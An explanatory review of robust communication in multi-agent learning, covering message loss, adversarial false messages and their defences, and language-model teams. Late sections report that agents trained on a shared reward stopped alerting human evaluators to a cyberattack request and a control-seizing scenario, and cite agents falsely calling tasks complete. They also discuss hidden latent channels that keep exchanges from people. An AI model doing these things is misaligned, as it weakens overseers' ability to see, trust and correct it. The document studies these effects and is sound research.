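A redundant message contains more than the minimum needed to convey its content. If a channel masks each symbol with a probability of 0.5, a symbol sent three times has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of getting through at least once.

*Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (Vital, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) tests whether agents learn redundancy without being taught it. A speaker sees a photograph and sends ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and a listener has to find the photograph among many candidates. The channel randomly replaces symbols with an "unknown" marker. The speaker is told whether the listener succeeded, but not which symbols were masked. Ten symbols leave room for redundancy, because five already allow 3.2 million different messages (20⁵) and the dataset has roughly one million images.

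The table shows accuracy for agents trained with 1,024 candidates. In the noisy condition, the channel masked each symbol with a probability of 0.5.

| Training | 1,024 candidates, no noise | 1,024 candidates, noise | 4,096 candidates, no noise | 4,096 candidates, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| With noise | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

Training with noise did not lower accuracy on a clear channel here, but it did when training was made easier by using only 16 candidates. On the clear-channel test with 4,096 candidates, agents from the easier training scored 0.39 if they had trained without noise and 0.27 if they had trained with it.

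With exactly five of the ten symbols masked, the noise-trained agents were right about 75% of the time. The agents trained without noise fell to that level with only one symbol masked. Vital and colleagues conclude that the noise-trained agents' messages are redundant. But part of the gap may arise because the other listeners had never received the "unknown" marker in training. Training a new listener on masked messages from the ordinary speaker would show how much of the gap comes from the speaker's code.

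The benefit was also specific to masked symbols. When the images were noisy and the channel was clear, the noise-trained agents did no better than agents trained without noise.

*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) tests its system, MARC, on "lossy" channels, where the loss comes from compression, not from dropped packets. Each MARC message is ten numbers long. The discrete cosine transform, a standard signal-processing method, rewrites the message as a sum of waves, and the sender transmits only some of the terms. At 40% compression it transmits six numbers, from which the listener rebuilds an approximation of the original ten.

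MARC's performance in two StarCraft tasks fell as compression increased, but its agents could still learn, and in one task they did much better than agents without messages. Because the compression works the same way at every step, agents can adapt their code to it during training. Packet loss removes whole messages at unpredictable times, so these results do not show that MARC would withstand it.

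### Predicting lost messages

The simplest response to a lost message is to reuse the last one that arrived. This works for short gaps, but if each message has a 90% chance of being lost, a gap lasts ten steps on average.

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, fill the gaps with predictions. Their module, Herald, attaches to a team that has already trained on a perfect channel, and does not change the agents' policies. Every agent broadcasts a summary of its situation and its last action at each step. Herald then works as follows:

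1. An error-detecting code discards damaged packets, so each message arrives whole or not at all, and the listener knows which ones are missing.
2. A recurrent network updates a summary of the team's situation, using the messages that arrived and the time since each teammate's last message.
3. A second network predicts each missing message and gives a confidence c between 0 and 1.
4. The listener uses the prediction in place of the message, but multiplies its attention weight by c before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

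For example, if a received message and a prediction would otherwise get equal weights, and c is 0.25, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2.

Hu and colleagues trained Herald by removing messages from recorded episodes and teaching it to reproduce them. They then continued training on episodes in which Herald was active, because its predictions change what the team does. The table shows the percentage of StarCraft battles won when each link lost 90% of its messages. MATCH, the best competing method, also predicts missing messages.

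| Map | No loss | Herald | MATCH | Reuse last message | Leave out lost messages | No messages at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 81.8 | 79.2 | 75.8 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 51.6 |
| 2s3z | 80.8 | 79.3 | 73.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 50.6 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 93.0 | 91.6 | 82.6 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 70.9 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 39.3 | 30.1 | 15.2 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| corridor | 57.9 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 16.5 | 13.5 | 6.1 |

On average, Herald kept 92.1% of the win rate achieved when no messages were lost. The figure ranges from 77% on the map 5m_vs_6m to 98% on 2s3z and 3s_vs_3z. On 8m, simply leaving out the lost messages preserved 91%, so the two hardest maps are a better test of prediction. On 5m_vs_6m, teams that reused old messages won less often than teams with no messages, which suggests that outdated information misled them.

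The comparison with MATCH is not entirely fair, because MATCH normally trains together with the team's policies, but Hu and colleagues attached only its prediction module to their already trained team. They report that training the policies further with the module made results far worse.

Herald also tolerated loss rates from 60% to 97.5%, and losses that came in bursts. A message that arrives too late for the agent's next decision counts as lost. A late message can also mislead a listener that takes it for a current one. Hu and colleagues delivered messages 10 to 30 steps old as if they were new, and these did less damage than the two other kinds of false message they tested.

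Herald can predict a lost message only from what the listener already knows and what other teammates' messages reveal. If a teammate's message about an unexpected enemy is lost, Herald cannot recover that information.

### How much damage false messages do

*Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) investigated which messages, agents and moments are most vulnerable. At each attacked step, the researchers used full knowledge of the system to alter messages to one agent. They compared teams that share their raw observations with teams that use short RIAL messages. The table shows the average number of collisions per episode on a large traffic task with up to 20 cars, for the most damaging method at each attack frequency.

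| Share of steps attacked | Shared observations | RIAL messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| About 25% | 13.55 | 0.44 |
| About 50% | 18.03 | 0.51 |
| About 75% | 22.00 | 0.67 |

RIAL's advantage is partly due to how small the alterations were. Each RIAL message is a pair of numbers, each either 1 or −1, so two different messages are at least 2 apart. Standen and colleagues moved a message by at most 1, no further than halfway to another valid message. The result shows that RIAL listeners tolerate distorted symbols, but not what would happen if an attacker swapped one symbol for another.

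Changing an agent's action often does little harm. When agents shared observations, one method of timing attacks changed the car's action at every attacked step, but the average number of collisions never exceeded 0.17. Another method changed the action at 96% of attacked steps and led to as many as 22 collisions. Timing seems to matter more than the number of changed actions, presumably because an unnecessary stop on an empty road is harmless.

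Which messages were altered mattered less consistently. In almost every scenario, altering the messages to which the listener was most sensitive did at least as much damage as altering random ones. On a small traffic task with shared observations, altering the sensitive messages lowered the reward from −1.33 to −3.24, while altering random ones lowered it to −2.43. On the large version of the task, the choice made little difference.

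In a navigation game, some alterations even raised the average number of agents that reached the goal, from 2.70 to as many as 2.89 out of three. The original policies therefore cannot have been optimal, although the method for choosing targets assumes that the agents are well trained.

False messages can be worse than none. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, agents without an effective defence sometimes did worse under strong attacks than agents that could not communicate.

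### Training against an adversary

In adversarial training, one network learns to send messages that lower the team's reward, while the agents learn to act well despite them. The two take turns training, so the agents keep receiving new false messages.

Evidence for this method is mixed. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) found that it helped agents finish tasks faster under strong attacks but made them slightly slower without an attack. Sun and colleagues found it no more robust than ordinary training, even though their agents had trained against two learned adversaries. In their tests, a new attacker learned to exploit the finished agent and could change several messages in any way, so agents that have learned to resist one set of attackers may still be vulnerable to another.

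Xue and colleagues address this by treating attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the team loses. They look for the message filter with the best result against its worst attacker:

max over filters of (min over attackers of the team's expected return).

One method keeps a growing collection of message filters and attackers, and trains each new filter against the existing attackers and each new attacker against the existing filters. Each filter has a detector, which estimates the probability that a message is false, and a second network, which tries to restore suspicious messages to their original form. The second network is also trained to leave true messages unchanged, so that the detector does less harm when it wrongly flags one.

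Xue and colleagues report that the method significantly improves robustness. Yu and colleagues doubt that restoring messages is practical, because a useful message contains something the listener does not know. If an attacker has replaced that information, the filter may have nothing to recover it from.

### Estimating how reliable each message is

Yu and colleagues' own system, ADMAC, reduces the influence of suspicious messages without trying to restore them. An agent first scores its possible actions from its own observations. Each message then adds to or subtracts from these scores:

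v = b + Σⱼ wⱼ f(o, mⱼ).

Here b denotes the agent's own scores, f(o, mⱼ) denotes the scores computed from message j and the observation o, and wⱼ is the message's estimated reliability, between 0 and 1. A softmax turns the total scores v into probabilities.

Suppose an agent's own scores are 0.5 for left and 0 for right. A true message adds 1 to left, and a false one adds 3 to right. If both messages have a weight of 1, the totals are 1.5 and 3, and the agent goes left with a probability of 0.18. If the true message has a weight of 0.9 and the false one a weight of 0.1, the totals are 1.4 and 0.3, and the probability rises to 0.75.

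To train the reliability estimator, Yu and colleagues replace many of a trained team's messages with random or deliberately harmful ones. They label a message reliable if it favours the action the agent would most likely have chosen without interference. Because the labels describe whether a message is helpful rather than genuine, a false message can count as reliable and a genuine one as unreliable. The estimator learns to predict these labels from the message and the agent's observation and memory.

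ADMAC performed best overall in three tasks with five agents each, under four types of attack. Agents with a perfect estimator did even better, so errors in judging messages limited performance. ADMAC's estimator works best when the agent can check a message against what it already knows. For example, an agent that has searched a square and found nothing can reject a message that the target is there. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMAC becomes less robust when messages contain information the agent cannot get elsewhere.

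A system can also judge senders instead of individual messages. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) looks for faulty or malicious agents among networked traffic signals, using their behaviour and how much the network trusts their messages. The results are AUC scores, which give the probability that a faulty agent looks more suspicious than a healthy one; guessing would score 0.5. On a grid of 25 agents, the score was 0.843 for a 10% attack that flipped observations. On a grid of 100, it was 0.982 for two other 10% attacks. Murimi stresses that detecting an agent is separate from limiting the damage it does.

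### Deciding by majority

Sun and colleagues' method, AME (ablated message ensemble), trains an agent to act on only k randomly chosen messages at each step. After training, the agent runs the same policy on every possible set of k messages and takes the action that the policy chooses most often. The agent does not need to identify which messages are false.

For example, an agent in a team of nine receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs when k = 2. If two of the messages are false, 15 pairs (6 × 5/2) contain only true messages, and the other 13 contain at least one false message.

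| False messages | Pairs with only true messages | Pairs with a false message | Votes needed for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 18 | 19 |

The guarantee, or certificate, holds if the winning action has more votes than there are pairs containing a false message. With two false messages, 13 pairs contain a false one, so an action with 14 votes must have at least one vote from a pair of true messages. If all 15 pairs of true messages agree, their action wins whatever the attacker sends.

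If the true pairs split eight to seven, however, the other 13 pairs could all vote for a harmful action and win. The certificate then doesn't apply, because it requires more than 13 votes. The agent can check whether it applies by counting votes, but has to assume a maximum number of false messages.

The certificate guarantees that the agent takes an action it might have chosen after seeing some pair of true messages. If the condition holds at every step, the agent's reward is no lower than the worst it could get by acting on such pairs. The action may still be poor, because two true messages may leave out something important.

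When actions are continuous, such as a speed, AME takes the median recommendation. If more than half of the sets contain only true messages, the median is guaranteed to lie within the range those sets recommend. With two false messages, 15 of the 28 pairs contain only true messages, which is enough, but with three false messages only 10 do. Sun and colleagues give the example of driving at 45 mph when true messages suggest 40 or 50. A value within the range is not always safe, though. If true messages suggest steering left or right around an obstacle, a value in between may lead straight into it.

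Smaller sets tolerate more false messages. If the agent considers one message at a time, three false messages out of eight still leave a majority of five true ones. With sets of three, two false messages leave only 20 of the 56 possible sets with all their messages true, which is less than half. But an agent that sees fewer messages at a time has less information to act on.

In Sun and colleagues' tests with k = 2, the reward with one or two false messages was close to the reward with none. With three, the guarantee no longer applied, but AME still did better than both adversarially trained and ordinary agents. If there are too many sets of messages to try, the agent can sample some of them, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

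AME cannot protect the listener in the speaker-listener task, because the listener receives only one message and so has no majority to follow. The guarantee also fails if a false message misleads honest teammates into sending false messages of their own, pushing the number of false messages above the assumed maximum.

AME relies on true messages containing overlapping information. Yu and colleagues found that it performed poorly even without an attack, because it prevents agents from using information that only one teammate has. Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, found an extreme case in Hallway, a task where agents must reach a goal at the same time and every message is essential. A system with AME succeeded only 5.3% of the time without an attack, while their own system, Herm, succeeded every time.

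### Does robustness require longer messages?

Herm is robust partly because its messages are long. It represents each property and value with a long random vector, such as one for "position" and another for a particular coordinate, and combines these vectors into a message. Long random vectors are almost at right angles to one another, so noise rarely makes one look like another. People can also reverse the combination to read the message.

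With only 32 numbers per message, the vectors became entangled and Herm performed poorly even without noise. In simpler tasks, 128 numbers were usually enough, but in harder ones 256, the length of a LangGround message, worked clearly better.

Redundancy does not always require extra bits. Vital and colleagues' messages had ten symbols with or without noise, so the agents could use spare capacity for redundancy. Herald sends nothing extra because it relies on regularities in teammates' behaviour over time, and AME uses the overlap between teammates' messages. The conflict between redundancy and compression is sharper when training has already removed everything predictable from the messages, because each remaining bit then matters more.

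The conflict is strongest when agents save bits by staying silent. In the earlier junction example, the speaker warns a car about traffic and says nothing when the road is clear, which is 90% of the time. If the warning is lost, the car takes the silence to mean the road is clear and drives on. With the opposite code, in which the speaker sends "clear" and silence means "stop", a lost message causes only an unnecessary stop, but the speaker has to transmit at 90% of steps instead of 10%.

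### Can filters reject true warnings?

A true warning from the only agent that can see a danger looks much like a false alarm. Suppose a car receives messages from eight teammates, and its policy brakes after any pair of messages that includes a warning but otherwise drives on. AME takes a majority vote over the 28 possible pairs. If one teammate warns of an obstacle, only seven pairs include the warning, so the car drives on by 21 votes to seven. With two warnings, it still drives on by 15 votes to 13. The car brakes only if at least three teammates warn it, so it ignores one or two warnings whether they are true or false.

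Filters that check messages individually can fail in the same way. Herald has an optional verifier that compares each message with a prediction of what the teammate would send, taking into account the prediction's uncertainty and what other teammates report. It replaces suspicious messages with predictions, so it may replace an unexpected warning with a description of an ordinary situation.

Hu and colleagues' results show that rejecting messages can remove useful information. In one test, false messages differed from the originals in 10 of their 33 fields, and agents could do better without the verifier than with it. They could even do better than with no attack, because the false messages always arrived with most fields correct, whereas the channel lost 90% of ordinary messages. Against other kinds of false message, the verifier restored much of the lost performance. However, Hu and colleagues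 trained a separate verifier for each kind, which assumes that the designers know what kind to expect.

A filter's usefulness also depends on how common false messages are. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 messages are false, and a filter catches 95% of them but wrongly rejects 2% of true messages. It will reject about 200 true messages and only nine or ten false ones. A filter may look better in training, where false messages are much more common. Replaced messages made up two-thirds of the messages in ADMAC's training data according to the paper's main text, or half according to its appendix.

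A warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably false. If a collision is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, a car should brake whenever the warning has more than a 1% chance of being true. Herald's verifier used a trust threshold of 0.5 when the researchers collected its training episodes. At that threshold, it would discard a warning with a trust score of 0.3, even though the car should brake.

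## Whether the findings carry over to teams of language models

In most of the earlier experiments, the agents' symbols meant nothing until training gave them a use. Language models learn a human language from text before they join a team, which Chen and colleagues treat as a key difference from agents that develop a code from scratch. Starting with a human language largely removes the problem of agents that had not trained together using opposite symbols for red and blue.

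The way the models are trained and the way they communicate determine which of the earlier findings still apply. Some teams exchange text without any joint training. Others exchange text and learn together from a shared reward. In a third group, one model passes numbers from inside its network directly to another instead of sending text.

### Text without joint training

A speaker can share a language with its listener and still not know what the listener needs to be told. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) tested pairs of language models on six tasks. One of these, *Filesystem Wrangling*, resembles speaker-listener. An explorer can read files but not change them, and an editor can change files but not look at them, so the editor depends on the explorer for the location of every file. The untrained model succeeded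 on 53.8% of the tasks. Agents that relied on prompts alone to collaborate succeeded on 25.3% when they worked in parallel and 4.6% when they worked in sequence.

People can read language models' messages without the grounding methods that small agents need, but the messages may not be true. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which agents often described a task as complete without having taken the necessary action.

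### Training a team on one reward

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams made up of a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists that it hires. All the agents run the same 120-billion-parameter model and differ only in the text they have read. They post on a message board, send direct messages and can read one another's full transcripts.

For each task, the algorithm runs 16 teams and calculates each team's advantage by comparing its total reward with the others', without using a critic. Every token (a word or part of a word) that the team's agents wrote gets that same advantage. If a team earns 8 when the average is 5, all its messages become more probable, including any that wasted time. Training favors useful messages only over many episodes, because they appear more often in successful teams.

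A time limit gives the agents a reason to communicate. Without one, a single agent could do all the work and earn the same reward later. The limit rose from two hours to just over five during training. The reward also penalised teams for hiring fewer specialists than their budget allowed, which encouraged teamwork directly.

After 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. A team of a CEO and up to eight specialists beat a single copy of the trained model on 12 of the 16, and by 3.6 percentage points on average. Two other models not trained in this set-up scored 2.7 and 5.2 points lower when they worked as teams, though this may just be because they were unfamiliar with the tools.

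Teams also generate far more text than a single agent, which could explain the gain. The table shows scores (%) for two comparisons that test this. In one, a single agent had to write as many tokens as the team. In the other, eight agents worked separately and a ninth copy of the model chose among their answers.

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent, as many tokens as the team | Eight agents without messages | Team |
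|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8 | 38.8 | 34.8 | 39.0 |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 37.0 |
| Web search (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3 | 20.7 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 41.6 |

Over 14 benchmarks, the team's average score was less than a point above that of the eight separate agents. Its advantage in speed was clearer, as it reached similar scores in just over half the time the separate agents took, and in about a third of the time the single agent took to write the same number of tokens.

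### Adding a central critic

Some researchers avoid giving the same credit to everything a team writes. Zarov and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi K2.5 trained only the coordinating agent and kept the others fixed, partly because it was unclear which agents deserved credit. Others use a central critic. MAAC, the standard version that Chen, Liu and Amato tested, uses the simple actor-critic update described at the start, but its critic reads the histories of all the agents. Every part of an agent's response gets the same advantage. A response can contain both a message and an environment action, so the critic does not value the two separately, whereas MACC does for small agents.

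The paper's own method, BCMAAC, adds a small recurrent network that summarises the information each agent has. The network has two extra training objectives, which are to predict the partner's actions and to predict facts the agent cannot observe. The correct answers come from the simulator's record of the finished episode, so they are available only in training. The critic takes these summaries as input instead of the long text histories. The table shows success rates, or answer-matching scores for the two web tasks, as percentages.

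| Task | One trained agent | Pair with MAAC | Pair with BCMAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a bridge from both ends in *Minecraft* | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Gathering resources in *Minecraft* | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Combining evidence from several sources | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Combining evidence in several languages | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
| Operating a simulated phone | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| *Filesystem Wrangling* | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

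With MAAC, pairs did worse than a single trained agent on two tasks, so a central critic doesn't guarantee that dividing the work will help. The test sets were also small. *Filesystem Wrangling* had 13 test tasks, so BCMAAC's 14-point lead over MAAC is about two tasks per run.

*History Matters* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which a central critic worked better when tasks were long or rewards were rare, while local critics could do well on shorter tasks with frequent rewards. This fits the finding for small agents that a central critic helps mainly when a local one is hard to train.

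In *LangMARL* (2026), the central critic describes in words how each agent contributed to the result, and another prompt turns this feedback into changes to the agent's written instructions. People can therefore read what the training changed, which they cannot do with a model's weights.

### How the messages changed

Zarov and colleagues found that the share of teams in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Writing and reading reviews took 900 tokens per hour early in training and 2,900 at the end. They also found that in software teams with a lead engineer, specialists messaged the lead 3.3 times as often as they messaged one another.

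Among small teams, those that spent 5–15% of their working time on coordination earned the most, and among large teams the best range was 15–20%. Teams above these ranges earned less. These are correlations, and teams with harder problems may have needed to coordinate more.

The agents' reasoning also became more clipped, with fewer uses of "a", "an" and "the", although the trend was uneven. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the time limit encouraged this. They did not measure it in the agents' messages, and the messages they quote from late in training are still ordinary English.

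A more worrying change is that agents can stop sending messages to the people who need them, even when the messages keep their ordinary meaning. In one test, other agents pressed the team to join a cyberattack. The team's agents refused throughout training, but the share of runs in which one of them alerted the human evaluators fell from 77% at step 50 to at most 3% from step 150 onward. Reports to humans also fell to near zero in a test about taking control from people, while in a third test they fell and then recovered. This may have happened because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, but the experiments did not isolate the cause.

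### Can a shared reward change what words mean?

Two agents rewarded only for the result could swap the meanings of "red" and "blue" and earn just as much. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained to maximise reward gradually lose the grammar and meaning of their language, a process researchers call language drift.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as

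LD(π) = E[KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))],

where x is a prompt, P is the distribution of human text and π is the model's. They prove that training on rewards for correct answers sets no upper limit on drift, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does. They also prove that limiting drift lowers the highest expected reward a model can reach.

However, this measure also rises when a model merely becomes more consistent. Suppose people write "the key is in room 5" and "room 5 has the key" equally often. A model that uses the first wording 99% of the time has a drift of 1.61, and one that uses it 99.99% of the time has a drift of 3.91, although both write ordinary English. Drift grows without limit as the second wording disappears. The proof about reward relies on the same effect, because the best-scoring model puts all its probability on one answer.

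Sullivan and Koller argue that this still matters on problems people usually get wrong. If a model kept writing people's faulty reasoning but gave correct answers, the reasoning would no longer mean what it used to. But the model could also write correct reasoning in plain words, which would be unusual but still readable. So the theorem does not show that reward can rise only if words change their meaning.

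The experiments are more direct evidence. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems, either with rewards or by imitation. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed which answer would follow. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses were less accurate after reward training than after imitation, while for Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, so drift may arise mostly when a model has to discover new behaviour.

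For Llama and Gemma, separate reward-trained runs of the same model were also worse at following one another's reasoning than imitation-trained runs were. The mismatch resembles the one between codes from different runs in Chauhan and Bera's experiment, but was much milder.

These results concern a single model's reasoning, which no partner has to understand. A partner does have to understand a message, so a speaker that changes a word's meaning on its own loses reward, which should help keep ordinary meanings in place. This effect is probably weaker when all agents share one set of weights, as in Avalon-M1, because a single update can change both how the model uses a word and how it interprets it.

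Partners can also shift together in what they mean by a word. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2020 experiment by Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman in which word meanings changed as small recurrent language models learned to play a communication game. Those models were far weaker than current ones, but the experiment shows that words can change meaning even when models start with human language.

*Multi-Agent Language Models* suggests penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour, freezing some of its layers or training only a small set of added weights. Such limits may reduce performance. Sullivan and Koller report that when the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero added a penalty to stop its reasoning from mixing languages, the text became more readable but the model performed worse.

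To check a team's messages for drift, researchers could use a model from outside the team's training to predict the listener's next action from the messages. If its predictions got worse as training went on while the team performed as well as before, the words would probably have acquired a private meaning. Replacing each message with a plain-English paraphrase would test this further, since a listener that relies on the ordinary meaning should respond the same way.

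### Passing internal states instead of text

For each token, every layer of a Transformer computes a key and a value, which work like the signature and content of a TarMAC message. The model stores both in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them.

When agents exchange text, the speaker produces one token at a time, and the listener computes new keys and values from those tokens. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a way to skip both steps:

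1. The speaker processes its input and keeps the resulting cache.
2. At each layer, the system joins this cache to the one for the listener's own instructions.
3. It renumbers the positions so that the two caches form one continuous sequence.
4. The listener starts writing, and attends to the speaker's cache as if it had read the same tokens itself.

The experiments in *Agent Primitives* use agents that run the same model, which ensures that the caches are compatible.

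Other systems send less. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) presents KITE, which sends the cache of a single layer, and describes several alternatives. One of these, CIPHER, sends an average of the vectors for all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the speaker gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4, the listener receives a blend of the two words' vectors and can take the uncertainty into account. Another, AC, inserts the hidden state of the speaker's last token into the listener's network.

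Speed is the clearest benefit. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, trained an adapter that translates one model's cache for another and sends a summary of the information the second model lacks. In early experiments with models that had been given different texts, this method was 8.5 times as fast as exchanging text and produced 23% more exactly correct answers.

*KVMARK* (2026) reports consistent accuracy gains over text in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and programming. However, Zhang and Emu found that even a message from the wrong problem can raise accuracy, so these gains do not show that the cache's content helped.

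Supporters of these methods argue that text discards too much information. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of eighteen systems, Liu (2026) calculates that a token carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state can hold more than 40,000. But these figures measure capacity rather than useful information, and a message of 100 tokens can carry up to 1,700 bits. LAMARL's predators did better with a few words than with raw observations, so sending more does not always help.

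Sending a cache also requires a fast connection. In a model with 32 layers, each storing 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value at 16 bits per number, the cache takes about a million bits per token. This is too much for the narrow channels for which small agents learned their codes.

Many of these methods need no training, so they do not produce learned protocols in the earlier sense. The speaker doesn't choose what to send, and the listener reads the cache with attention layers it already had. Passing on a full cache is more like sharing a raw observation over a perfect channel than sending a learned message. Adapters such as Latent Cache Flow do learn, but they learn to translate between two existing models.

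### What readers lose

When models exchange text, they also leave a record that people can search and check, whereas a cache leaves only numbers. A probe or decoder could turn some of those numbers into words, but the listener might rely on the rest, as with LangGround's vectors. A full cache can also contain the speaker's instructions and everything it has read, so the listener may receive information that nobody meant to share.

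False messages are also harder for people to notice. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark to reveal whether someone has altered a cache in transit. The watermark would not expose a speaker that creates a misleading cache itself. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) studies that threat by comparing cache and text channels in teams with malicious members.

Liu reports that the field has settled on a compromise in which models use text for final answers and explanations and internal vectors for the steps in between. People can then read the team's conclusions, but not the exchanges that led to them.

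### Testing whether the models listen

Researchers have run the most direct listening tests, such as the message swaps described earlier, on models that exchange internal vectors.

The evidence is less direct for teams trained together on text. Zarov and colleagues' eight separate agents had no messages, but they also had no CEO or division of labour, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of messages. *Filesystem Wrangling* provides better evidence, because the editor cannot look up file locations. A pair that succeeds on most tasks is probably using the explorer's messages, although some locations may appear in the instructions or be easy to guess.

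A stricter test is simple to run because the messages are text. A researcher could replace one file path in the explorer's message with another valid path, leave everything else the same and see which file the editor changes. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the researcher would have to run both versions many times. The false path would also have to be plausible, because an editor that rejects an obvious error may still rely on the explorer's ordinary messages.
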